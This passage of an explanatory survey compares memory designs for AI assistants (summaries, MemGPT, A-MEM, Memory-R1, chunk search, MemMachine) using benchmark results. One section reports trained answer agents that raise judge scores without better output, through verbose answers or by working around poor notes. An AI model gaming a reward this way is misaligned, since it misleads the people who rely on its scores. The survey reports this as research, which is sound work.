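Anthropic gave Claude a similar memory in 2025, which summarised chats after they ended. According to Digital Applied, Claude rewrites its summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. It also keeps a separate memory for each project, so what the user discusses in one project doesn't carry over into general chats. This separation is close to what Willison wanted from ChatGPT.

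Updating the summary daily causes a delay that note-taking during the conversation avoids. If a user mentions a new nut allergy at breakfast and asks for a cake recipe in a new chat that evening, the summary may not include the allergy yet. More frequent updates would shorten the delay but use more computing. Digital Applied reports that Google's Gemini instead combines a profile distilled from past chats with the user's most recent messages, which cover whatever the profile doesn't yet include. An assistant could also save urgent facts during the chat and leave the rest for later, much as ChatGPT did in 2025 when it had both a list and a summary.

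In May 2026, Anthropic introduced background consolidation for developers' agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It is also called dreaming, but Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, explains that Anthropic designed it for memory that a team's agents share, not for a profile of one person. An agent often needs to remember how to get around an obstacle in its work.

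Glasp, which makes a tool for saving and annotating web pages, reports that the legal AI company Harvey found its agents completed about six times as many tasks in tests once they could carry workarounds from one session to the next. This result has little bearing on user profiles. An agent soon finds out if its note about a workaround is wrong, because the workaround fails. But an assistant that has misjudged someone's taste in restaurants may never find out, because people often ignore a bad suggestion without explaining why.

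### Whether users can check the profile

The most serious objection to a rewritten profile is that the user can't easily tell where it came from. The assistant might have inferred "Eats fish but no meat" from a dozen recipe requests instead of a single remark. Some inferences are also more sensitive than anything the user meant to reveal. Chaudhary contrasts "I have a peanut allergy", which a user chose to share, with a chronic illness inferred from repeated questions about symptoms.

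Digital Applied adds that a background process can introduce errors by rewriting a correct entry while the user is away. A stale saved memory, by contrast, is wrong because nothing has changed it, so a user who checked the list last month still knows what it contains. Suppose the process reads several chats in which the vegetarian user plans meals for her meat-eating brother, and it deletes the line about her diet. She has no reason to check the profile, since it was right the last time she read it.

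OpenAI gives users a page that summarizes what ChatGPT remembers, sorted by subject. Users can add or update information and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. Individual details have the options "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again" next to them. Users who want more than the summary can ask ChatGPT about a subject in a chat.

Letting the user read and correct the profile page works well for mistakes she notices. She can read the page in a few minutes, and one correction can fix an error that would have taken several deletions in a long list. The page helps less with silent revisions, because she would have to remember the earlier wording to notice a change. It also shows only the highlights, so a detail that affects the answers may not appear on it. If she asks ChatGPT for the rest, she has to rely on the model's own description of its memory.

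Much of this follows from how OpenAI presents the profile, not from background writing itself. Glasp notes that Anthropic's process for agents writes its conclusions to files that people can read, whereas ChatGPT users see theirs only through the summary. According to Arize, Anthropic also keeps the previous state of the memory, so a team can restore it after a bad revision. Reece (2026), who reviewed his ChatGPT memories on the day of the release, made a similar comparison with the agents Codex and OpenClaw, whose plain text memory files he called "fairly transparent".

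Most ChatGPT users, unlike developers, are not used to comparing two versions of a file, but an assistant could do it for them. A short notice after each rewrite, such as "Removed: is vegetarian", would let the user in the example catch the mistake before it affected a recipe. Links from each statement to the chats it came from would show her that the meat dishes were for her brother.

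## Letting the model organise its own memory

A designer can give the model some storage and a few commands, and let it decide what to write, where to put it and when to reorganise. With a list of facts or a rewritten profile, the designer instead chooses the structure before the user's first conversation. For example, OpenAI's travel recipe has fields for home city and seat preference, and Mem0's original rules allow four operations on a note.

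The main argument for letting the model organise its own memory is that people differ in what they need an assistant to remember. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two invented users. Alice works on her cooking for months and asks about travel only in passing, while Bob is planning a honeymoon and occasionally wants a recipe. A rule that keeps recipes and drops trips would suit Alice but not Bob. Needs also vary within one person's life. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to keep her manager's final decisions, her partner's emotional reactions and a colleague's technical conclusions.

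A designer can add more fields but can't foresee every hobby, illness and family arrangement. The model has at least read the conversation before it decides. A system that relies on the model's judgement should also improve whenever the model does, unlike a fixed set of fields.

In return, the developer gives up some predictability. With fixed fields, a program can check that every allergy is in the allergy field. If the model chooses where to store facts, one user's nut allergy may be in a note about baking and another's in a note about health, and the assistant has to find it in either place.

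### MemGPT's small block and large store

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave a model control over its own memory when GPT-4 could read only 8,192 tokens at a time. It borrowed virtual memory from operating systems, which move data between small, fast memory and a large, slow disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. In MemGPT, the context window takes the place of the fast memory.

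The prompt has three parts. Read-only instructions explain the memory and its commands. A fixed-size block called the working context holds key facts about the user and the character the assistant is playing, and only the model's commands can change it. The third part is a queue of recent messages that begins with a running summary of older ones.

Two databases sit outside the prompt. Recall storage has every message, and archival storage has any other text the model wants to keep. The model moves text between these places by writing function calls, which are commands in its output that a program carries out:

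1. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the program adds a warning to the queue.
2. The model can then copy whatever matters from the queue into the working context or the archive.
3. When the window is full, the program removes the oldest messages and folds them into the running summary.
4. The removed messages stay in recall storage, where the model can search for them later.

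The model can also request another run immediately after a command, so it can search, read the results and search again before it replies. If a command fails, for instance because the working context is full, the program returns the error and the model can shorten the block and try again. The answering model now chooses when to write and when to retrieve. If a user has a nut allergy, the model should put the allergy in the working context, where every later prompt includes it, and leave last year's cake recipe in the archive.

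To test recall, Packer and colleagues had a model write questions about the conversations in Multi-Session Chat. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it read a summary of the past sessions, and 92.5% as part of MemGPT. But MemGPT could search the complete messages, so the comparison mostly shows that searching a transcript works better than reading a lossy summary, and is weak evidence of how well the model organised its memory. GPT-4 could also have read each conversation in full, since each had only about 60 messages, or 3,000 tokens by Packer and colleagues' estimate of message length.

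The design has a weakness that the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls "memory blindness". A model may never search for a fact it has archived because it no longer has any sign that the fact exists. If the allergy is in the archive and the user asks for a cake, nothing in the prompt indicates that the model should search. The always-visible block protects against this only for the facts that the model put there.

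### A-MEM's linked notes

MemGPT lets the model move text around but doesn't give the notes structure. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is designed to add structure without a fixed schema. It is based on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping one idea per card and linking the cards. Xu and colleagues object that a graph database with predefined relations can only file new knowledge under the categories it already has.

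Each A-MEM note contains seven things:

m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L}

Here c is the original text and t is its timestamp. A model writes the keywords K, the tags G and a short contextual description X. The embedding e is computed from c, K, G and X, and L is the set of links to other notes.

When a new note arrives, the system finds the notes with the most similar embeddings, and the model decides which of them to link to it. The model then considers each of these similar notes in turn and may rewrite its keywords, tags and description based on the new note. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that A-MEM's released software does the linking and rewriting in a single model call, so each new memory requires two calls in total.

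The invented user said she was vegetarian in May and mentioned in September that she had started eating fish. The September note would probably link to the May one. The model might then change the May note's description from "the user's diet" to "the user's diet until September 2026, when she began to eat fish". Her original words stay in the note. This keeps more information than Mem0's original DELETE, and unlike Zep's end dates, it can record that only part of the old fact has changed.

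Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo, scoring answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o-mini, A-MEM scored 45.9 on questions that combine several sessions, compared with 18.4 for the same model reading the full conversation. A-MEM's score fell to 31.2 without revision and to 24.6 without links or revision. On adversarial questions, which ask about things nobody said, the model did better reading the full conversation, scoring 69.2 compared with 50.0 for A-MEM.

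Later comparisons are less favourable to evolving notes of A-MEM's kind. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory designs under the same conditions, including notes of this kind and a plain embedding search over the original text. The two were compared across three answering models and two tests of conversational memory, LoCoMo and the short version of LongMemEval. The plain search was faster in all six comparisons and more accurate in five. With Qwen3-32B on LoCoMo, it scored 58.2%, compared with 45.2% for the evolving notes.

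Evolving notes did slightly better when the task was to apply a preference. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the 5,000 questions of PersonaMem v2. A-MEM scored 48.9% with one answering model and 40.8% with another, compared with 46.0% and 39.1% for a search of past conversations. Linking and rewriting notes may help more with understanding what a person is like than with recalling what she said on a given day. But the gains are small for so much extra work, and giving the model the full history beat both methods.

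### Claude's topic files

In 2026 Anthropic moved Claude's memory closer to this view. Claude used to summarise chats after they ended, but it now adds topics to memory during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user who mentions that a project deadline has moved to September doesn't need to add "remember this", and the next conversation starts with the new date. Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing Claude longer tasks, uses the same memory.

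This removes the delay of a daily summary, but Claude stores health information such as an allergy only for users who turn on a setting. Claude also can no longer look at a month of chats together before it writes.

Claude's memory appears in the settings as a list of short files, one for each topic, and users can read, edit or delete any of them. A user who corrects her company's old name in one file will get the right name in every later conversation. ChatGPT's memory page shows only highlights of a longer profile, whereas Anthropic says the files contain everything Claude remembers. Separate files also limit the damage from a bad rewrite, since a mistake in the file on cooking doesn't affect the one on work. The research system SoMem similarly uses linked documents that keep the source text.

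Ordinary files may also suit language models because they are familiar. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found that a model with no special training already chose file operations over dedicated memory tools, presumably because its original training data contained so many of them. With further training, a small model using files completed 54.4% of its test tasks, compared with 48.0% for the strongest alternative, a model trained to compress its own history. These were long tasks for software agents, so the result is better evidence for storing memory in files than for any particular way of describing a person in them.

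### Teaching a model to take notes

In all the systems so far, a developer writes a prompt explaining what a good note is, and the model follows it as well as it can. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory-R1* that this isn't enough, because the model gets no feedback on whether its notes later turned out to be useful.

In an example from LoCoMo, a man called Andrew has adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentions another dog, Scout. An untrained Llama model treated the new name as a contradiction. It deleted two notes about Buddy and added one about Scout, so its notes mentioned only Scout. After training, the model updated the first note to say that Andrew had adopted Buddy and later Scout.

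Nobody could realistically label the right operation for every remark in thousands of conversations. Yan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Memory-R1, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, has two models. The memory manager receives a new piece of information x and the related notes M, and chooses an operation o and the text m′ that goes with it:

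(o, m′) ~ π(· | x, M)

The symbol π stands for the probability the manager currently gives to each possible output. The operations are Mem0's ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP. A program applies the chosen operation to the store. The second model, the answer agent, then uses the notes to answer a question about the conversation. The manager's reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 if it doesn't.

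Yan and colleagues tried two ways of turning rewards into learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the manager makes several attempts at the same decision, and the update compares each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ, its advantage, measures how much better it did than its group. Suppose the manager makes four attempts at the note about Scout, and only the one that chose UPDATE leads to the right answer, "two dogs". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. UPDATE gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get −0.6 each. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

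mean(ρᵢAᵢ) − β · KL

where ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Raising ρ for UPDATE and lowering it for the others increases the total. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

The alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how well the manager is likely to do, and compares each attempt with that estimate. It also clips ρ to a narrow range around 1, so that no single lucky attempt changes the model too much.

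The answer agent stays frozen while the manager learns, so that better answers can be attributed to the manager. Then the manager stays frozen while the answer agent learns to pick the useful notes out of 60 search results before it replies. GPT-4o-mini prepared the temporary stores of notes on which the manager practised. The training set had only 152 questions, all from LoCoMo, and the remaining LoCoMo questions were used for validation (81) and testing (1,307).

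The table gives the percentage of test answers that a model judge marked correct for two small models. In the imitation row, the models learned by copying examples from GPT-5, using the same 152 questions and no rewards.

| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's prompts, no training | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

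Training clearly helped both models, but the case for reinforcement learning in particular is weaker. Imitation alone gave Llama 13 of the 17 points it gained and took Qwen to within half a point of the best result, while PPO did worse than imitation with both models. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger model to copy, but a developer with access to one could get most of the benefit from imitation, which is simpler.

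### Whether the notes themselves got better

A higher test score can come from better notes or from better reading of the same notes. When Yan and colleagues examined the answer agent separately, training raised its judge score from 47.8 to 62.7, so much of the overall gain may have come from better reading. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, criticise systems that train both models because the answer agent can learn to work around incomplete or cluttered notes, which raises the score without improving the notes.

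The examples of trained notes are also mixed. In one LoCoMo conversation, Joanna, who is allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur, says she would love two turtles and has just found out that she is allergic to cockroaches. The untrained manager deleted the notes on her existing allergies and her fondness for turtles. The trained manager kept both, which is much better, but its new note lists her as allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", and then repeats the turtles and cockroaches. An exact-match reward on short answers wouldn't penalise these flaws.

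Fei and colleagues see a deeper problem in the reward. A long conversation contains hundreds of facts and a test covers only a few, so most notes never affect the score. When an answer is wrong, the reward doesn't show which step failed. The operations that matter are also rare. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) rebuilt Memory-R1's design with an untrained GPT-4.1-mini and counted 65,411 operations over 1,400 sessions. Of these operations, 89.3% changed nothing and only 1.2% were deletions, although a wrong deletion is the hardest mistake to undo.

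Fei and colleagues address this by asking many more questions. Their model writes notes on about ten turns of conversation at a time. For each stretch, it makes eight attempts from identical copies of the store, and a frozen model answers questions about what that stretch introduced. Further questions combine facts from several stretches, and credit goes to the notes that supplied the evidence. A penalty for storing too much stops the model from copying everything down. The attempt with the highest total score becomes the store for the next stretch, so the model has to work from its own earlier notes, as it would in use.

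The resulting model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. It averaged 55.5% across four memory frameworks, compared with 54.6% for Claude Opus 5 in the same role. Fei and colleagues ran a fifth of the benchmark questions, so the gap is too small to rank the two, but a model that matches a frontier model at note-taking and is much cheaper to run is useful in practice. Others have changed the reward in similar ways. According to *CMI-Mem* (2026), FineMem and MemBuilder also write extra questions about each session, and AgeMem adds handwritten rules for good memory management.

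### Learning what one user needs kept

Memory-R1 trains a single manager for all users, so the problem of Alice and Bob returns. Training on LoCoMo teaches the manager what people are generally asked about, but not whether Alice or Bob is the one planning a honeymoon.

Chen and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and give it a written policy for each of the user's contacts or activities. A policy might read "From my manager, keep final decisions and deadlines". It becomes an extra input to extraction, and a model revises it from the user's feedback:

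notes = E(conversation, P)

P′ = U(P, feedback)

E is the model that extracts notes, P is the current policy and U is the model that updates that policy. Because the policy is ordinary text, a user could read and correct it.

AdaMem was tested on five invented stories, each lasting ten weeks and involving six people who discuss overlapping subjects. Every week the system answered ten questions and was told whether its answers were right. AdaMem averaged 84.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for Mem0, and stored 9% fewer notes. A store containing only the facts that the user cared about would have scored 96.2%, about the same as reading every conversation, so choosing better notes could still improve accuracy a lot.

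The policies themselves were often good. When the simulated user explained what she wanted kept, the policy's match with her real preference rose from 53% in the first week to 95% in the tenth. Without the explanation, the model had to guess from her corrections, and 46% of its substantial changes made the policy worse.

Following the policy was harder than learning it. Even with explicit feedback, the extracting model left out only 20% of the distractors (related details that the user didn't want), compared with 11% for Mem0. Models seem prone to keeping too much. AdaMem's accuracy lead also shrank on a larger sample, from 9 points over five stories to 1.5 points over 20 new ones in the same setting, and it was ahead in only 12 of the 20.

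The system that In and colleagues test makes a simpler decision, which is whether to store anything at all from a session. Their test follows 20 invented users for up to 32 months, with a limit of 200 notes per user. When the system knew exactly which subjects each user would return to, it could skip the rest. It then kept many more of the facts that mattered and answered more questions correctly. This helped most when storage space was most limited.

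In practice, models were too poor at judging which sessions to keep for this to work. Two of the three methods did worse than the usual approach of storing everything. The best method, which kept a running outline of each user's projects, brought only marginal gains. With GPT-5-mini, it missed 2% of the sessions worth keeping but stored 65% of those that weren't. When a long project ended and the user moved on to casual topics, it kept filing new chats under the old project.

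Skipping whole sessions also carries a risk that this test doesn't measure. Bob may want nothing remembered from his occasional recipe requests, but he could mention a nut allergy in one of them. Because In and colleagues designed the casual sessions to contain no facts worth keeping, a system never loses points for ignoring them. A real assistant would need to check even throwaway chats for such facts.

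### Whether the training carries over

If the reward depends on test questions, a model may learn to write notes that suit the test. LoCoMo's questions mostly have short factual answers, such as a date or the number of dogs. Training on them rewards a manager for recording dates and numbers, but gives it little reward for recording that someone likes to be teased or wants bad news first. Yan and colleagues saw a similar problem with the answer agent. When they rewarded it for satisfying a model judge instead of matching the reference exactly, its judge score was higher (63.6 against 57.5), but its answers became long-winded. When asked whether two people had studied together, it added an explanation about an online programming group instead of just replying "Yes".

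To test whether the gains carried over to another benchmark, Yan and colleagues ran their LoCoMo-trained system on LongMemEval without further training. Llama's score rose substantially with GRPO, from 44.2 to 55.4. Qwen's rose from 53.2 to 57.8 with GRPO but fell to 47.4 with PPO. They used the "oracle" version of LongMemEval, which leaves out the unrelated chats, so the manager had much less irrelevant material to filter out. On questions about changed facts, where skill with UPDATE and DELETE should matter most, Llama's score with GRPO rose only slightly, from 51.3 to 52.6.

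He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, also trained on 152 LoCoMo questions, but they trained only the answering model. Word overlap on LongMemEval rose from 0.141 to 0.147, while scores on questions about time and preferences fell slightly. Adding 60 LongMemEval questions to the training set gave the best overall results on both tests. The experiment was small, run on a single graphics processor with groups of only four attempts. An exact-match reward taught the model nothing because all four attempts usually failed, so none had an advantage over the others, and the researchers had to reward partial overlap instead. Their results are better evidence of the risks of narrow training data than of how well Memory-R1 works. Memory-R1 is hard for outsiders to test directly because its trained weights aren't public, and In and colleagues had to use an untrained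 model in their comparison.

Lu and colleagues trained a note-writer by imitation on PersonaMem v2. Its notes list each belief about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it scored 53.7% to A-MEM's 48.9% with one answering model. They then tested the same note-writer on VitaBench 2.0, where an assistant orders deliveries and books travel for simulated users. It had the highest average score of the memory systems they compared. It scored well above an untrained version of the writer with one of the two assistants (0.357 to 0.290), but slightly below it with the other (0.329 to 0.341).

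Lu and colleagues' system also has an advantage over ordinary note-taking systems because it rereads the history after the user makes a request and writes only what that request needs. When they hid the request from the system, accuracy on PersonaMem v2 dropped from 53.7% to about 40%. A model that takes notes months before the user asks a question can't use the request to decide what to write, and training can teach it only roughly what people tend to ask.

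The best evidence that a trained memory manager transfers to new settings comes from *MemRSI* (2026), which trained a manager on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to seven other settings. The manager improved results in all seven, and its notes stayed useful when a different model read them, so it is unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one benchmark or one model.

*Fortunate Recall* instead favours rules that people can read and that work from the first day without training. It also suggests combining such rules with a trained manager, either as its starting point or as a limit on what it can do. One such rule could prevent the deletion of an allergy unless the user says it was a mistake. This takes one line of code and protects Joanna even if no test question is about her.

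## Keeping the conversations and searching them

A model that takes notes has to predict what will matter later. Suppose a user mentions in March that her sister's dog can't stand fireworks. The model will probably not record this, because the remark isn't about the user and seems to have no use. When she asks in December for help planning New Year's Eve at her sister's house, the detail is gone. If the system had kept the transcript, it could use the December request to search for the remark, and wouldn't have had to decide in March whether to save it.

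The strongest argument against using notes as the main memory is that the note-writer has to guess what later requests will need. This applies to fact lists, rewritten profiles and self-organised files. Training can improve the guess but can't reveal the request in advance, which is why Lu and colleagues' note-writer did much worse when it couldn't see the request.

A fact can lose detail even when the model records it. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) describes a programmer who asks the assistant to use type hints (labels for the kind of data a function handles) "everywhere". A summary keeps the preference for type hints but drops "everywhere". In an artificial test of such details, a model that searched the original text gave the exact wording 91.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% for a model that read summaries. Notes with a supporting quotation did as well as the original text,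 at 93.0%, but only for remarks that the note-writer had noticed.

### Reading everything or searching it

The simplest way to use a transcript is to put all of it in the prompt, so that no fact is lost in note-taking or missed by a search. This works very well on LoCoMo's short conversations, where *ContextFact* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini answered 84.0% of questions correctly when given the full conversation and 63.9% when given only the results of a plain search. But rereading a long history takes a lot of compute, and eventually the history no longer fits in the prompt.

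The alternative is to search the transcript and read only the relevant parts. A program first cuts the text into chunks. An's setup uses a common chunk size of 512 characters, or about 130 tokens, and ends each chunk at a line break. Neighbouring chunks share 100 characters, so a sentence at the boundary is less likely to lose its context. A LoCoMo conversation becomes roughly 250 chunks. Larger chunks keep more of an exchange together, but fewer fit in the prompt. In one of An's tests, increasing the chunk size from 512 to 768 characters raised accuracy from 43.1% to 47.2%.

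BM25 ranks the chunks by the words they share with the question. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) gives the version that the search software Lucene uses by default:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · [f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1)] / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl)]

IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words q in the question Q. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in chunk D, |D| is the chunk's length in words, and avgdl is the average chunk length. N is the number of chunks, and n is the number that contain q. IDF makes rare words count for more. The constant k₁, here 1.2, limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b, here 0.75, sets the penalty for long chunks.

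Suppose the user searches 100 chunks for "Singapore hotel". Four chunks contain "Singapore", which gives it an IDF of 3.11, and 20 contain "hotel", which gives it 1.59. Three chunks of average length would score as follows:

| Chunk | "Singapore" | "hotel" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for a quiet hotel in Singapore | once | once | 4.71 |
| She compares hotel loyalty schemes | never | three times | 2.51 |
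| "I land at Changi on the 6th and need somewhere to sleep" | never | never | 0 |

Using "hotel" three times instead of once raises its contribution by only 57%, so the chunk with both words scores much higher. If that chunk were twice the average length, its score would fall to 3.34.

The last chunk is also about finding a hotel in Singapore, since Changi is the city's airport, but BM25 can't detect this. Embedding search probably would, because it compares meanings and doesn't need shared words. It is less dependable for exact strings such as a booking code, so many systems combine the two. The choice may matter less than these differences suggest. When An tried BM25 and two embedding models on the same LoCoMo chunks, accuracy stayed between 43.1% and 43.8%.

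### An experiment that changes only what the system stores

Comparisons between memory products usually change the search method, the answering model and the notes all at once. An built one system and changed only what it stores. One version stores chunks, labelled with the turn and the date of the session. The other stores notes that GPT-4o-mini extracts from 40 turns at a time. Each note has one of eight types, such as decision, event or relationship, and includes a quotation from the source. From there, both versions work in the same way:

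1. A combined embedding and keyword search finds 30 candidates.
2. A reranker, a model that reads each candidate together with the question, picks the best 15.
3. GPT-4o answers from those 15, and GPT-4o-mini marks the answer.

The main test used 699 of LoCoMo's harder questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What GPT-4o read | All | Combining sessions | Time | Open-domain |
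|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 59.9 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Chunks | 43.9 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| Chunks and notes | 42.5 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 42.7 |
| Notes | 28.0 | 22.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 |

Chunks beat notes on every type of question, with an even wider gap on LoCoMo's 841 questions about single facts (82.6% to 49.3%). On the short version of LongMemEval, chunks scored 67.4% and notes 45.4%. But on LoCoMo, reading everything beat searching chunks by as much as searching chunks beat taking notes. LongMemEval's histories are over four times as long, and chunk search scored higher there than the 60.6% Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o reading the whole history, although a different judge marked those answers.

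This comparison may be unfair to notes because chunks are longer. A note has 30 to 60 tokens, and 15 notes gave GPT-4o a prompt of only 1,191 tokens, compared with 2,127 for 15 chunks. To account for this, An let the system retrieve up to 60 notes, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. Accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 29.2%, so most of the missing answers weren't in the additional notes either.

Longer pieces could also help by keeping neighbouring sentences together. To test this, An cut the transcript into pieces about as short as notes, without changing a word, and used GPT-4o-mini to answer. These pieces scored 32.2%, compared with 26.5% for notes. When An included enough pieces to match the length of the chunk prompt, they scored 36.2%, compared with 42.8% for chunks. Size therefore explains 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap between chunks and notes in this run, and most of the rest seems to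 come from rewriting the transcript as notes.

The other controls changed little. Chunks without overlap still scored 42.8%. With embedding search alone, chunks scored 41.8% and notes 27.5%. Linking related items in a graph didn't help the chunks, and notes scored 29.2% when extracted once per session instead of every 40 turns. Seven judges from five companies all put chunks 13 to 17 points ahead. The gap grew to 20.7 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the notes, so it isn't just a weakness of older models.

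An also ran the official Mem0 software to check whether the experiment's own notes were unusually bad. With GPT-4o for both extraction and answers, Mem0 scored 54.7% on the usual 1,540 LoCoMo questions, and chunks scored 69.9%. Their scores were almost the same on questions that combine sessions, but on questions about time, Mem0 scored 19.3% and chunks scored 59.2%.

To find out where the notes failed, An looked at questions that only the chunk version got right. For 58 of these, the answer appeared word for word in a single turn of the conversation. No note contained the answer for 17 of the 58. For another 23, the answer was only in a stretch of conversation that the system had copied as background, and for the remaining 18, the search or the answering model failed. One lost fact was that a character called Caroline is single, which the conversation only implied.

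A simpler search of the original conversations, split into undated chunks, scored 27.6%, about the same as notes. It gave the model ten results and used no reranker. On questions about time it scored only 14.0%. An attributes this to the missing date labels and the shallower search. A developer who stores transcripts without dates may therefore gain nothing over notes.

Searching chunks also made the model less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. On 446 questions about things nobody had said, it declined 6.5% of the time with chunks and 15.0% with notes. Both rates are poor, but a chunk on the right subject seems to make the model more likely to answer. An tried three remedies, and each made the model decline many questions it could have answered. One remedy raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 10.8% to 59.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones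 from 44.6% to 25.6%.

Notes did score higher in one test, with 81.0% against 55.5% for the best chunk search. In that test, An had planted facts that each fitted exactly one type of note, and the questions combined two or three of them. A travel company that knows it will need seat preferences and meal choices is closer to this case than a general chat assistant is. The experiment also covers only questions about past conversations, so it doesn't show whether chunks are better for following preferences.

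Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *ContextFact*'s results for GPT-4.1-mini, plain chunk search scored below A-MEM (68.4%) and slightly above Mem0 (62.1%). This partly fits An's account, because A-MEM keeps the original text inside each note. SeCom, which cuts conversations by topic, scored 71.6%, so cutting every 512 characters can also be improved on.

### MemMachine

*MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that keeps every message as the user or assistant wrote it, with the sender, time and session. MemVerge, a company that sells memory software, built the system. It splits each message into sentences and computes an embedding for each one. When a sentence matches a search, the system retrieves the full message, the one before it and the two after it. A reranker sorts these groups of messages, and the answering model reads the best ones.

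The neighbouring messages are included because people rarely restate the subject. If the assistant suggests three restaurants and the user replies "The second one sounds perfect", a later question about where she wanted to eat has little in common with her reply, but more with the assistant's message before it.

MemMachine uses the transcript as its record of what happened, but it also keeps notes. A language model summarises recent messages and extracts a separate profile of the user's preferences and lasting facts.

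On LongMemEval, MemMachine reached 93.0% with GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues tried a dozen configurations on the same 500 questions, so the best score is probably slightly inflated. Accuracy depended heavily on details of the search. With GPT-5, raising the number of retrieved messages from 20 to 30 increased accuracy from 87.0% to 91.2%, but retrieving 50 lowered it to 89.0%. Putting "user:" in front of the query added 1.4 points, because the assistant's long messages had been crowding out the user's short ones.

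The MemMachine paper concludes that how a system recalls its data matters more than how it stores it. The evidence for this is thin because the paper tested only one change to storage, splitting messages into sentences, which added 0.8 points. On LoCoMo, MemMachine scored 90.5% with GPT-5-mini, while the same model scored 91.7% when it read the full conversation. As in An's experiment, searching didn't improve on reading the whole history when it fits in the context window.

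### What search misses

Defenders of notes can reply that search finds only what resembles the question, as with the knee pain and the sports league. A request for a birthday cake recipe doesn't resemble "walnuts make my throat swell", but a note in the prompt prefix needs no search. LoCoMo scores understate how much this matters for a chat assistant, because people seldom mention their allergies and preferences when they ask for something.

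Some questions take more than one search because a later query depends on what an earlier one finds. To plan dinner for "the friend I met in Porto", the model must first identify the friend and then look up what they eat. MemMachine has an optional mode for such questions, in which a model searches, reads the results and rewrites the query up to three times. This raised accuracy from 91.2% to 93.2% on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different articles, but made no real difference on LoCoMo.

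Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, went further by giving a model only the raw text, with commands to search for words and open passages. This method had the best average rank of those tested across chats, documents and records of software agents' work. Systems that organised the material in advance had often discarded what a question needed. HippoRAG, for example, retained the answer to only 10% of a sample of questions about agents' work. Keeping the raw text avoids this loss, but the model still has to find the evidence by searching. On LoCoMo, the word-searching model scored only 45.0%, compared with 61.5% for reading everything and 62.0% for LightMem, which builds its memory in advance.

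Chunks can also cut an exchange in half. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) avoids this by having a model write two to five longer, self-contained notes per conversation. Each note covers a whole exchange and names the people involved, so the result depends less on where the text is cut. This addresses the complaint that notes are fragments, but the model still chooses what to include. An tested notes that stay much closer to the source, without deliberately leaving anything out. They scored about 36%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary notes and 47.4% for chunks in the same set of runs.

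A message in a transcript also isn't marked as out of date when a fact in it changes. When the user who now eats fish asks for dinner ideas, a search may return her message from May, "I'm vegetarian and need quick dinners", and miss the one from September. Zep would have given the old fact an end date. This caused less trouble than one might expect on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, where MemMachine answered up to 96.2% correctly. In An's experiment, chunks scored 77.8% and notes 69.4% on these questions, though with only 72 questions the difference could be chance. The questions ask directly about the thing that changed, so a search is likely to find both the old and new messages, and their dates show which is current. A dinner request is harder because it doesn't mention a change of diet, so the search isn't directed at the newer message.

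Finally, a transcript store keeps every private thing the user has typed, including a friend's diagnosis or an angry draft she never sent. Unlike a list of notes, two years of chats are too long for her to check. Wang and colleagues note that an organisation can run MemMachine and its models on its own computers, which keeps the messages away from outside companies but doesn't reduce what the store contains. Deleting a subject is also difficult. If she wants the assistant to forget the diagnosis, someone has to find every message that alludes to it, and a search that misses the walnut message could miss some of those too.

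## How much is lost when a conversation becomes notes

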